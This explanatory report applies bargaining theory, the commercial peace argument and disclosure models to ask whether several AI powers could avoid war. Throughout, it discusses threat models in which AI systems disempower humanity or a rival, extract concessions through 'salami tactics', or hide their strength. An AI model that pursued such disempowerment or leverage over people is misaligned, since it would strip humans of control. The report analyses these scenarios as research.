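# Could many AI powers avoid war? Bargaining theory, commercial peace and the decline of great-power war

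## What is the claim that many AI powers could live in peace?

Governments, companies, and perhaps AI systems acting on their own account may all control advanced artificial intelligence at the same time. Writers on the long-term future disagree about whether such a world could stay at peace. Some expect rivals with no ruler above them to arm against one another until somebody attacks, and they propose a single supreme authority to prevent this. Others answer that war leaves nearly everyone who fights it worse off than a settlement would, and that capable AI actors would settle instead. They conclude that the goal of peace alone doesn't justify putting one authority over everything. The dispute draws on older work in political science and economics about why states fight, whether trade restrains them, and why the great powers have so rarely fought each other since 1945.

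In this report, "AI power" means any actor whose strength depends on advanced AI, whether a state, a firm or an autonomous AI system.

### One authority or many

The usual word for the single authority, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could qualify if nearly everyone adopted it and enforced it on the rest. Many agents with separate aims can live inside a singleton, much as citizens do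 in a liberal democracy, but none can rival it. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A multipolar world has several AI powers, none of which can impose its will on all the others. The powers need not be equal. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "multipolar" more narrowly, for a future that several superintelligences shape through cooperation or conflict. The broader definition here also includes states and firms that use AI as a tool.

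The argument for a singleton starts with an arms race. Suppose two powers can each build a weapon that would ruin the other. Both would be safer if neither built it, but neither can trust the other to hold back and nobody above them can enforce restraint, so both build it. The same happens with each new weapon, and sooner or later an accident, a crisis or a temporary lead turns the race into a war. An agency above both powers could forbid the weapon and punish whoever built it. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among the coordination problems that may be unsolvable while there are many independent agencies at the top level. He also thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

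The fear of racing is current. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo counts a third world war among the dangers of a race to superintelligence. His remedy, however, is a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down, which shows that someone can take the danger of war very seriously and still look to an agreement between rivals for the way out. (Whether such a treaty would amount to a single authority is a question of its own.)

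A singleton also has drawbacks, as Bostrom acknowledges. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and better-run societies can serve as models for reform. If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and none of these correctives is available. Trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with real power, could itself start the war it was supposed to prevent.

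Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AI powers to a world with one. They suppose that each new general-purpose, power-seeking AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one such system defeats all others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will be friendly, and humanity will have advocates and possible coalition partners. With fifty AIs whose values are independent of one another, the chance that none is friendly is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half a percent. The chance could be higher if developers all use similar training methods, because the systems may then go wrong together. Many powers are safer than one only if persistent conflict between them is unlikely enough, since humanity could become a civilian casualty of prolonged fighting.

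They also ask whether a multipolar world would come about at all. In their simplest model the leading AI disempowers its rival if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where lag time measures how far the rival trails behind the leader. With average values of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, and modest spread around each, a single winner is almost certain. With 15, 30 and 3, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent. But the model takes for granted that the leader will attack as soon as it can. Defenders of multipolar peace dispute exactly that assumption.

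### The reply, in four premises

Different writers stress different parts of the reply. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. War destroys resources. Rivals who understand their situation therefore have some peaceful settlement open to them that leaves both better off than fighting would. (Political scientists call the theory behind this the bargaining model of war.)
2. Advanced AI actors would be good at finding such settlements and at keeping them.
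3. Trade raises the price of fighting, because war with a trading partner also destroys the future gains from dealing with that partner.
4. Great powers have already gone decades without fighting each other directly, and they did so with no ruler above them.

Therefore a multipolar world need not end in war, and the wish for peace does not by itself justify a singleton.

The conclusion is only that rivalry without a ruler does not have to end in war. The risk of war could still be substantial, and a singleton might still be worth having for other reasons.

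Premise 1 establishes only that a deal exists. Rivals can still miss it, because they misjudge each other's strength or because each expects the other to break its word later. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which has the least historical evidence behind it. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AI systems might make peace between states, reduces the problem to two requirements. The AIs must be able to construct a deal, and the humans must trust the AIs. On this account, opposed goals are mostly no obstacle, because two rational agents who want the same thing and cannot both have it would still prefer a lottery weighted by their strength to a costly fight. The exception is agents who value each other's losses for their own sake, a case the essay regards as contrived. Trust looks like the harder requirement, because a government would have to stake its survival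 on the advice of a system it may be unable to inspect.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a detailed version of the third premise for relations between humans and AIs. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans and AIs could then make many small, repeated deals, so each side would have future gains to lose by turning violent. An earlier version of their article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, compares this with the way economic interdependence tends to promote peace between states. Salib and Goldstein also identify many ways in which catastrophic conflict could still arise even if AIs had these rights.

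The fourth premise is an existence proof. On the usual count, no two great powers have fought each other openly since the Korean War ended in 1953, even though no world government restrained them. This refutes the view that armed rivals without a ruler must always go to war within a generation or two. It is much weaker evidence about how often they will, since it covers a single period and nuclear weapons were present throughout.

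### Barnett's version

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models, has challenged the first premise more forcefully than most. The fullest exchange began when Leong (2024) shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One step in his argument was that disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of goals that differ from ours, so AIs with such goals would try to do it.

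Barnett replied that this step would also imply that large countries try to conquer the world, since their goals differ from everyone else's, yet they generally do not. In his view, most social scientists explain this by the cost of war rather than by moral restraint. His central claim is that war is "usually costlier, riskier, and more wasteful than trade" between parties who are rational, adequately informed and able to negotiate. The parties do not need to share values. He points out that standard economic models already treat people as wholly indifferent to the welfare of strangers, and that economists have extended those models to firms, countries and alliances, rarely finding that war is the normal state of affairs. He considers the models robust to differences in power as well as in values, the two features people usually cite when they say that AI will be different.

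Most people Barnett has talked to predict that genetically enhanced humans, or human minds running on computers, would trade and compromise with ordinary people rather than try to disempower them. They tend to explain this by saying that such beings would share human values. Barnett thinks this explanation is wrong. In his view, the losses they would suffer in a fight restrain the strong, and would restrain an AI just as well.

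An obvious objection is that no country has ever been strong enough to take over the world, so we can learn little from countries' restraint. Barnett answers that it is easy to pick out a subset of humanity that controls more than 99 percent of all wealth. Those people could rule everybody else if they acted together, but they don't, largely because nothing unites them, and AIs might be just as disunited. He also argues that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology, just as a gun confers little power where everyone else has one too. Here his argument depends on the world being multipolar, and it is much less reassuring if one system pulls far ahead before the others have comparable technology.

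When the writer Wei Dai objected that war between humans and AIs could start in many ways, Barnett agreed that such a war is plausible, perhaps more than ten percent likely, and denied only that it is the default outcome. He also doubted that the sides would divide neatly into humans and AIs. Wei Dai pointed out that nobody has seen a war between humans and AIs, so beliefs about who would win one could be wildly wrong. He added that the human side would have no obvious way to know that an AI faction which agreed to peace would not dispossess it later, once the faction had grown stronger. Barnett's appeal to the losses war causes answers neither worry, since both describe how rational parties can fail to reach a deal that would spare them those losses. A comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai on a different forum, LessWrong, partly inspired *Will AI and humanity go to war*, a post that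 introduces a full paper. The paper applies the same bargaining theory and concludes that failures of information and of commitment are especially likely between AIs and humans.

### Three kinds of actor

Barnett and Wei Dai were arguing about humans and AIs. The claim about a multipolar world also covers other pairings, and the evidence differs by type of actor.

The evidence is most direct for states armed with AI. Historians and political scientists have centuries of wars, treaties and narrow escapes to study, and human leaders in familiar kinds of government would still decide whether to go to war. But AI may change what a state stands to gain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts, like Barnett, from the observation that a settlement should be better than fighting. It reaches a pessimistic conclusion because a state's AI capabilities are hard to see from outside, and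 the first state to build superintelligence might gain a lead so decisive that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. There is little like such a lead in the historical record.

Firms compete fiercely but hardly ever use violence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) uses Microsoft as an example of an actor in the middle of a continuum of power. Nobody could easily shut it down like a simple tool, and it could not easily take over the world. The paper is about AI safety rather than war, but the example helps to show what a strong and peaceful AI power might look like. It is weak evidence for peace without a ruler, because Microsoft's good behaviour mainly shows how a firm acts under governments with courts and police. The English and Dutch East India companies raised armies and used them when they traded where no such authority could reach them.

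There is no historical record for autonomous AI systems, so the case for peace among them rests on theory, on analogy with people and states, and on whatever experiments with present-day models can show. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* discusses a hopeful analogy from the economist Robin Hanson: if AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, people could live comfortably on what they own in a world that AIs run. The objection is that AIs might be able to coordinate in ways humans can't, such as by something like merging with one another, and analogy with humans is least reliable where AIs' abilities are new. AIs that could merge would have less need of a common law, and human property would lose the protection that came with it.

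### What counts as war, and what peace leaves open

War here means the organised use of force to destroy or seize what another power holds. This includes large cyber attacks, such as a campaign to cripple a rival's computing infrastructure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect cyber warfare to be one of the main ways AI agents compete, and an AI power could lose its data centres or control of its own models without anyone firing a shot. The definition excludes ordinary espionage, price wars and lawful takeovers, however much harm they do.

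A world could avoid war in this sense and still go badly for the people in it. Bostrom notes that arms races are costly even when nobody fights. Several of his other reasons for wanting a singleton have little to do with war: a race to colonise space that uses up the resources it is meant to win, extreme inequality, and competitive pressures that slowly select for ways of life nobody would have chosen. Many readers would find Barnett's own picture of a peaceful future unsettling. In the exchange that Leong started, he called it acceptable, and more or less the default, for less than one percent of world income to go to humans, provided they have a high absolute standard of living and are generally treated well.

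## Why would rational rivals ever fight?

If rivals could reach a settlement that both prefer to fighting, it is hard to explain why they would go to war, since both know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war.

Fearon asked whether two clear-headed states could still end up fighting. He set aside wars that leaders start out of folly or because other people will do the fighting and dying, though he thought these causes important. If clear-headed states could still fight, greater intelligence alone wouldn't abolish war, and the hope that AI powers will settle their disputes would need further support.

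### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize, such as a piece of territory, that is worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting itself imposes losses of cA on A and cB on B, in the same units as the prize.

A's expected result from fighting is

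p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA,

so A will accept any share of at least p − cA. B's expected result from fighting is 1 − p − cB. Since a settlement gives B 1 − x, B prefers settling as long as 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. B will therefore let A have anything up to p + cB.

Every share between p − cA and p + cB beats war for both sides. This is the bargaining range. Its width is (p + cB) − (p − cA), or cA + cB. The probability p drops out, so the range is as wide as the total cost of the war, whoever is stronger. (Where the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the range stops at 0 or 1.)

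Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. A can expect 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 from fighting, so it wants at least 0.60 from a deal. B can expect 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, so it will let A have as much as 0.85. Any share for A between 0.60 and 0.85 leaves both better off than war. If they settle at 0.70, the same as A's chance of winning, each side saves exactly what the war would have cost it.

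The two sides still have to agree on a point within the range. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, A makes a single demand that B must either accept or fight over. If A knows B's costs, it demands 0.85 and B just barely accepts. If B made the only offer, A would get 0.60. Both want to avoid war, but each wants as much as possible of the 0.25 between these two outcomes.

The model expresses the costs of fighting as fractions of the prize's value. If the same rivals dispute something ten times as valuable and the damage from fighting stays the same, the costs shrink to 0.01 and 0.015, and the range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.715. A deal still exists, but a much smaller misjudgement of the odds is enough to make the rivals miss it. Control of the most advanced AI could be such a prize.

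The model also includes only the losses that the fighters care about. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) distinguish conflict that is harmful by the AI systems' own standards from conflict that is harmful by human standards but perhaps not by theirs. Two AI systems might fight a war in which each lost little by its own standards but the people living nearby were ruined. Those people's losses would not widen the bargaining range.

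### The link to Coase's theorem

Economists have a similar general result, the Coase theorem. It holds that rational agents who can bargain without friction and pay each other freely will reach the outcome with the greatest total value. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage to a laundry next door, and a filter would cost $40. The filter saves $60 that the two can share, whichever of them has the law on its side, so they should be able to agree on a payment that gets it installed.

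*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) applies this argument to states, which have no court above them. They bargain from what each could expect to win by force, rather than from legal rights as the factory and the laundry do. War destroys value, so the weaker side should pay the stronger a tribute instead of fighting. The theorem requires that both sides know the relevant facts and that nothing limits the payments between them.

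Rivals who never fight may still arm heavily. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a poor country, North, and a rich one, South, each divide their resources between guns and butter. South then offers North some butter, and North either accepts it or attacks. The winner of a war takes all the butter, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns.

The Coase argument can rule out war without ruling out an arms race. If North has resources of 1, South has resources of 8, and a war costs North 0.5, then in the model North puts everything into guns, while South makes 2 units of guns and 6 of butter. North would have a one-in-three chance of winning a war and taking the butter, so fighting is worth 6/3 − 0.5 = 1.5 to it. South gives North 1.5 units of butter, and there is no war. But the two countries still turn a third of their combined resources into unused weapons, because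 each side's weapons determine the size of the transfer and the model doesn't allow them to agree on arms limits first.

### Why the lack of a ruler is not enough

The case for a singleton starts from the fact that rival powers have no authority above them. Political scientists call this anarchy, and many have treated it as a basic cause of war. Kenneth Waltz, whose work Fearon takes as the standard statement of this view, wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it."

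Fearon replies that this explains why states are free to use force, but not why they would choose to. If war would leave both sides worse off than an available deal, the lack of an authority above them doesn't by itself stop them from taking the deal. The security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbour less safe, doesn't explain the choice either. A frightened neighbour still has reason to look for terms that would spare them both a war. Someone who wants a singleton for the sake of peace therefore has to say which obstacle to agreement it would remove.

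Another common explanation, that states fight when they expect to gain by it, is incomplete because it ignores what they could gain by settling. *Causes of War*, a lecture by Slantchev (2005), gives an example in which two states dispute territory worth $10 billion. A would win a war 65 percent of the time at a cost of $2 billion, and B would win 35 percent of the time at a cost of $1 billion. A can therefore expect a profit of $4.5 billion from fighting, and B a profit of $2.5 billion. Those profits total $7 billion, so by settling the two states would have another $3 billion to share. Splitting that surplus evenly would give A $6 billion and B $4 billion. A state deciding whether to fight should compare war with the settlement it could get, because a war that is better than nothing can still be worse than every deal in the bargaining range.

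### What the result assumes

The two sides must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall inside the bargaining range. Payments can help, since a side that gets too little of the prize can take the rest in money.

The argument assumes that neither side likes risk. A side that is neutral about risk values a 70 percent chance of the whole prize as much as a certain 70 percent of it. A side that dislikes risk prefers the certain share, which makes a deal easier. A side that likes risk prefers the gamble, and if both sides do, there may be no deal that both prefer to war. Suppose, in the example with p = 0.7, that each side values a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. A would then demand at least 0.77 of the prize and B at least 0.39, which add up to more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that many leaders have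 liked risk, because a ruler who kept taking these bets would sooner or later lose his state. He names Hitler as a possible exception.

The argument also assumes that each side acts as a single decision-maker, but the people who choose war are often not those who suffer from it. Suppose that citizens bear all the costs in the same example, and that each ruler personally gains 0.05 from being at war, through glory or a firmer hold on office. A's ruler now wants at least 0.75. B's ruler wants at least 0.35, which leaves at most 0.65 for A. No deal satisfies both rulers, although many would suit both populations. The assumption could also fail for firms, whose managers and owners have different interests, and for a large AI system, which might consist of many parts with slightly different goals.

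The model also assumes that the two sides could in principle agree on the odds of winning, but real states often estimate them differently. Fearon answers that there is only one true probability, so rational states should realise that some deal would be better for both sides than war, even if they can't tell which deal that is.

### How rational rivals can miss a deal

Under these assumptions, an explanation of war has to identify what stops the two sides from reaching a deal within the range. Fearon finds only two such explanations convincing. One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and it can get better terms by bluffing, so its rival can't trust what it says.

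The other is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the deal to a war, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, so the other can't rely on it. Anarchy does matter here, because a ruler who could enforce agreements would remove the problem. If one side is growing stronger, for instance, war can break out even when both agree exactly about their relative strength.

Fearon accepts that a stake the rivals can't divide could also cause a war, but he finds this explanation less persuasive, because the side that goes without it can usually take something else as compensation.

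Slantchev adds the costs of peace to the list. Keeping the peace may require both sides to stay armed, while the winner of a war could disarm. In the example with p = 0.7, suppose an armed peace costs each side 0.13 in total. A would then need a share of at least 0.73 to prefer peace, but B would concede no more than 0.72, so no division would make both prefer peace. Baliga and Sjöström exclude such cases by assuming that peace always produces more in total than war. That assumption is reasonable for most disputes, but less obviously so for an arms race that absorbs much of what both sides produce.

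None of this predicts how often wars will happen. Fearon concedes that secrecy and anarchy are always present in international politics, so neither can explain by itself why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. To explain that, we need to know three things that AI might change: how much the sides would lose by fighting compared with the value of what they are fighting over, how fast power is shifting, and how much each side can find out about the other.

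### Would sufficiently rational agents never fight?

Some writers on AI think that the obstacles would disappear if the rivals were intelligent enough. The strongest form of this claim came up in a 2017 LessWrong discussion. One participant had suggested that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because neither could prove to the other what it wanted. An agent could show its source code, but the code might be fake.

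Another participant replied that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. He argued that war wastes resources and happens only because the two sides disagree about who would win. Agents that reasoned well enough would agree on each side's chance of winning and divide the resources in proportion. In the example with p = 0.7, A would get 0.70 of the prize, which is inside the range.

A third participant cited Fearon's article in reply, arguing that the claim left out commitment problems and that it wasn't clear superintelligence would make binding promises possible. When war is a real possibility, each side also has a motive to exaggerate its power, so reasoning well isn't enough to make them agree on the odds. Fearon's result also applies to unified actors, and superintelligences might not be unified.

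The defender of the claim replied that two AIs about to fight could instead agree on a procedure for predicting the result, such as a simulated war, and bind themselves in advance to accept the outcome. If one had a secret advantage, the other could promise it a larger share on condition that the advantage passed inspection. The critic suspected that a lack of information serious enough to make the sides fight might also keep them from agreeing on the procedure. Others pointed out that even revealing the existence of a secret weapon would prompt the enemy to look for it, and that agents might cheat on the promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* has since provided a formal framework for this kind of exchange, in which agents can make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do.

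Much of the disagreement was about the word "rational". The defender said that his standard was closer to a mathematical ideal than to human beings, and that it included the ability to make binding commitments. He also thought that a way of deciding wasn't rational if it predictably left everyone worse off. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, but real AI systems might not meet that definition.

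For game theorists, a rational agent only has to do as well as it can for itself, given what it knows and what it expects others to do. Two such agents can fight, as Baliga and Sjöström show with a version of the North and South model in which only North knows what a war would cost it. Suppose South thinks there is a one in five chance that North is tough, meaning that war would cost North only 0.5. Otherwise North is weak, and war would cost it more than it could win. If war would cost South 1.5, their formulas imply that a weak North sometimes arms as a bluff, South sometimes refuses to pay, and war breaks out about 7 percent of the time, although neither side has made a mistake.

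Rivals might still fight even if they had no secrets and every promise were credible. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) assumes that AI agents have no private information in Fearon's sense and make only commitments they can prove. They can still bind themselves to incompatible demands, because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. In the example with p = 0.7, A might bind itself to accept no less than 0.80 while B binds itself to concede no more than 0.65. Both figures lie inside the bargaining range, yet the result is a war that neither wanted. Most formal models assume that agents predict each other's commitments correctly, but this one doesn't. How often agents would make this error is an empirical question the model can't settle.

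The strong claim is therefore false unless one defines rationality to include the solution. A weaker claim is still defensible, since intelligent agents would have good reason to look for ways around these obstacles and might be better at it than people are. DiGiovanni takes roughly this view in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, where he expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. Even the defender on LessWrong admitted that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which almost nothing is known.

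### Peaceful terms can be harsh

The bargaining range moves with the balance of power. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.70 to 0.95 and the costs of war stay at 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, A expects 0.85 from war and demands at least that much. B now expects 0.05 − 0.15, or a loss of 0.10, so it would rather hand over the entire prize than fight. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.85 and 1 to war, including the one that leaves B with nothing.

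Slantchev's lecture cites the case of Czechoslovakia. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mountainous border region that contained the country's entire defence system. The Czechs were too weak to resist Germany alone, and they lost the region without a war. A year later Germany annexed the rest of the country, again without a fight.

The same arithmetic applies to people facing a much stronger AI system. If the system would win 99 percent of the time and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 1 percent of what is in dispute, it has no reason to accept less than 98 percent. Barnett may be right that the losses from fighting would deter such a system from attacking, but in this example they protect at most 2 percent of what people hold. To keep more, people need some other source of strength or an AI that cares about them.

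A weak side can also lose everything gradually. Baliga and Sjöström describe a contest over a fixed stock of resources in which whoever holds more is more likely to win a war. North makes every offer, and can come back each period to ask for more. It never asks for so much that South would rather fight, and each concession makes the next one easier to extract. In their simplest case North's share grows each period by

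cS × (1 − δ)²,

where cS is South's cost of war and δ is what a payoff one period from now is worth today. If δ is 0.9 and a war would cost South as much as the entire stock yields in one period, North gains one percentage point each time. Economists call this "salami tactics", because North takes the whole thing slice by slice. It doesn't always run to the end, since under other assumptions about how resources turn into military strength the division settles down earlier. But where it does, a world of several AI powers could turn into a singleton without a war, through a series of deals that each looked better than fighting.

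## Would AI powers know enough about each other to settle?

Private information, one of Fearon's two main explanations of war, can make rivals miss the bargaining range in two ways. They may disagree about who would win, or one may knowingly take a chance on the other being weak.

### When both sides expect to win

Let pA be A's own estimate of its chance of winning, and let pB be B's estimate of that same chance. A will accept any share of at least pA − cA, and B will concede up to pB + cB. Some share suits both only if

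pA − pB ≤ cA + cB.

If A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the total cost of the war, no deal exists that both would accept. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Suppose war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. If A puts its chance at 0.80 and B puts it at 0.60, A wants at least 0.70 and B will concede up to 0.75, so they can still settle. If B instead puts A's chance at 0.50, it will concede no more than 0.65, and they fight. Pessimism on both sides doesn't prevent a deal. If A puts its chance at 0.50 and B puts it at 0.80, they can agree on anything from 0.40 to 0.95.

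A more valuable prize leaves less room for disagreement. If the prize is worth ten times as much and the damage from fighting stays the same, a gap of three percentage points between the estimates is enough to rule out a deal.

It is harder to explain why the two sides' estimates would continue to differ. If B is also ready to fight, B may know something A doesn't, so A should lower its estimate of its own chances. Rivals with the same facts and the same methods of reasoning should end up with similar estimates. Lasting mutual optimism therefore requires that one side is hiding facts or that the two sides interpret shared facts differently. Governments have badly misjudged their odds in the past. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war* gives the Bay of Pigs invasion as an example of an attacker greatly overestimating its chances.

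### Gambling that the other side is weak

War can also start when nobody's estimate is unreasonable. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.50, and war would cost A 0.10. B is either tough, in which case war would cost it 0.05, or weak, in which case war would cost it 0.30. B knows which it is and A doesn't. (These figures are invented for illustration, and the arithmetic comes from no published study.)

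A tough B will concede up to 0.55 and a weak B up to 0.80. Suppose A makes one demand, which B must accept or fight over. If A demands 0.55, B accepts whatever its type. If A demands 0.80, a weak B accepts but a tough B fights, and war is worth 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 to A. If t is the chance that B is tough, the higher demand is worth

0.80 × (1 − t) + 0.40 × t = 0.80 − 0.40t

to A on average. That is more than 0.55 whenever t is below 0.625, so A gambles whenever it thinks the chance of a tough B is less than 62.5 percent.

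Given what A knows and cares about, the gamble is not a mistake, though it can look reckless from outside. When t is 0.60, the higher demand is worth 0.56, so A accepts a 60 percent risk of war for an expected gain of one hundredth of the prize.

A tough B can't solve this by announcing that it is tough, because a weak B would make the same announcement. If A believed it, A would demand 0.55 of the prize instead of 0.80, and the weak B would keep an extra quarter of the prize. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. If B could prove its type, A would demand the most that B would give up without fighting, and there would be no war whether B was tough or weak.

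### Could AI powers prove how strong they are?

Much of the hope for peace among AI powers rests on their ability to prove their claims to each other. Verifiable disclosure means revealing private information in a form that the other side can check. Sometimes the possibility of such disclosure is enough to make all sides reveal all their private information. Clifton and colleagues trace this argument, known as unravelling, to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981.

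Suppose that B's chance of winning is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, and that A considers these equally likely. B can prove the true figure without using any resources, and the two will settle on a share for B equal to A's best estimate of that figure. If B never proved anything, A would estimate 0.5. If its figure is 0.8 or 0.6, B gets a larger share by proving it. But then A can infer that a silent B has either 0.4 or 0.2, and its estimate for a silent B falls to 0.3. B then also gains by proving a figure of 0.4. B has nothing to gain from proof only if its figure is 0.2, so A can infer that figure from B's silence.

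The argument holds only if B can prove its strength without using up resources or weakening itself, and A knows that B can. B must also gain from being thought strong, which isn't true in the gamble on weakness. There A makes the only offer and takes everything the two sides save by avoiding war. A tough B ends up with 0.45 whether it fights or accepts A's demand of 0.55, so it gains nothing by proving its strength.

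*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines cases like this, where the other party would use the truth to push the discloser down to the least it would accept. It finds that being able to show hard evidence can leave the discloser worse off in some equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The gamble shows how this could happen. If A thinks the chance of a tough B is 70 percent, it plays safe, and a weak B keeps 0.45. Once B can prove toughness and A expects a tough B to do so, a weak B reveals its weakness by staying silent and keeps only 0.20. A weak power could therefore have good reason to resist a system that makes disclosure possible, even though disclosure may prevent wars.

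A player can also choose which true statements to make based on their effect. In a small example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player picks whichever move has the better worst case. Her opponent truthfully commits to a particular reply to the move she was avoiding. This improves that move's worst case, so she switches to it, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. Even when an AI power can check a disclosure, it still has to ask why its rival chose to reveal that fact.

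AI systems could prove things to each other in a way that people can't. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an AI system could copy itself and let its counterpart examine the copy until satisfied. If full exposure would reveal a fatal weakness, both sides could have copies inspect each other in private and report back only what the bargain requires. The procedure suits autonomous AI systems best. A state could let a rival test a copy of one of its military models, but the state's leaders can't be copied, and its willingness to fight would still depend on them.

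### Disclosure with conditions attached

Suppose that A and the outside world put A's chance of winning at 0.50, but B has a secret weapon that cuts it to 0.30. A would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the disputed prize by fighting, and B would lose 0.05. A doesn't know about the weapon, so it wants at least 0.40 of the prize, but B will concede no more than 0.35. If B reveals the weapon, A can build a defence and restore the even odds. B therefore prefers to keep it secret, and the two go to war.

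In 2022, DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed making the disclosure conditional. A first binds itself to divide the prize according to the true odds and not to use what it learns against B. B then reveals its strength and its weapon. A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.70, whereas fighting would really have been worth only 0.20 to A and 0.65 to B. The example in Clifton and colleagues has the same structure, except that the two sides hold a lottery weighted by the true odds instead of dividing the prize.

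Agents who can disclose their private information conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium, meaning that there is no other outcome they would all prefer. Clifton and colleagues conclude that if agents keep their secrets and fight, conditional disclosure must have been infeasible for them.

That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agents must be able to verify what they are told. They must also be able to make binding promises whose terms depend on the other side's binding promises, and it is far from obvious that AI powers could. Even then, they can miss the peaceful equilibrium if they misjudge each other's commitments, as in DiGiovanni's model. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme requires agents to reveal their models' source code. This may be impractical, and commitments built for different systems may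 not work together.

### What stands in the way of proof

B would have less need for conditions if it could prove its odds of winning while hiding the weapon that produced them. Clifton and colleagues note that unravelling would then work again, but that it may be difficult to reveal only the odds. A cyber attack, for example, may depend on a single flaw in the rival's software, and a convincing demonstration would probably help the rival find and repair it.

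An inspector with a copy of an AI model could read all of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and still be unable to tell what it would do in a war. *Will AI and humanity go to war* points out that designers don't write a model's plans into it. The plans emerge from training, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may use surprising strategies elsewhere. Running the copy helps, since a successful test proves that the model can do something. If the model fails, it may still have the ability, because the inspector may have asked in the wrong way. The inspector would also need some assurance that the model they inspected is the one that would fight.

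Some actors may be so complex that rivals struggle to judge their willingness to fight. Clifton and colleagues imagine far-future AI civilisations whose willingness depends on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. In the near term, a state's willingness to fight depends on its leaders, allies and public, so even sharing the weights of all its AI models would not fully reveal it.

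Whether AI systems know enough about each other to settle also depends on which abilities they gain first. Building a more transparent successor may be slow, and a system that stops to do it could fall dangerously behind its rivals. If AI systems can start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves, the early ones may be little better than people at overcoming secrecy. Clifton and colleagues consider this most plausible early in a transition with several competing AI systems. Rivals would also have the least experience of each other then.

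Clifton and colleagues warn that small improvements in disclosure could increase conflict even if perfect disclosure would end it. The gamble on weakness illustrates how. Suppose A starts out thinking B is 70 percent likely to be tough, so A makes the safe demand and there is no war. An imperfect test of B then raises A's estimate to 90 percent half the time and lowers it to 50 percent the other half. After the lower reading A gambles, and half of those gambles meet a tough B. The better information has raised the risk of war from zero to 25 percent, while a perfect test would bring it back to zero.

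### Is AI strength unusually hard to measure?

Goldstein argues that it is. *Will AI and humanity go to war* is about a war between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, so his reasons may not all apply to other rivals.

Developers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. Human armies mostly fight with familiar kinds of weapons against enemies whose spending they can estimate. A war between AIs and humans would have no precedent, and the two sides might fight it over information and control of the internet instead of territory. AI systems are also opaque and can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Goldstein also points to differences between the two sides. A biological weapon might do nothing to a computer,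 and an AI would have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses by human standards and might make decisions in nanoseconds.

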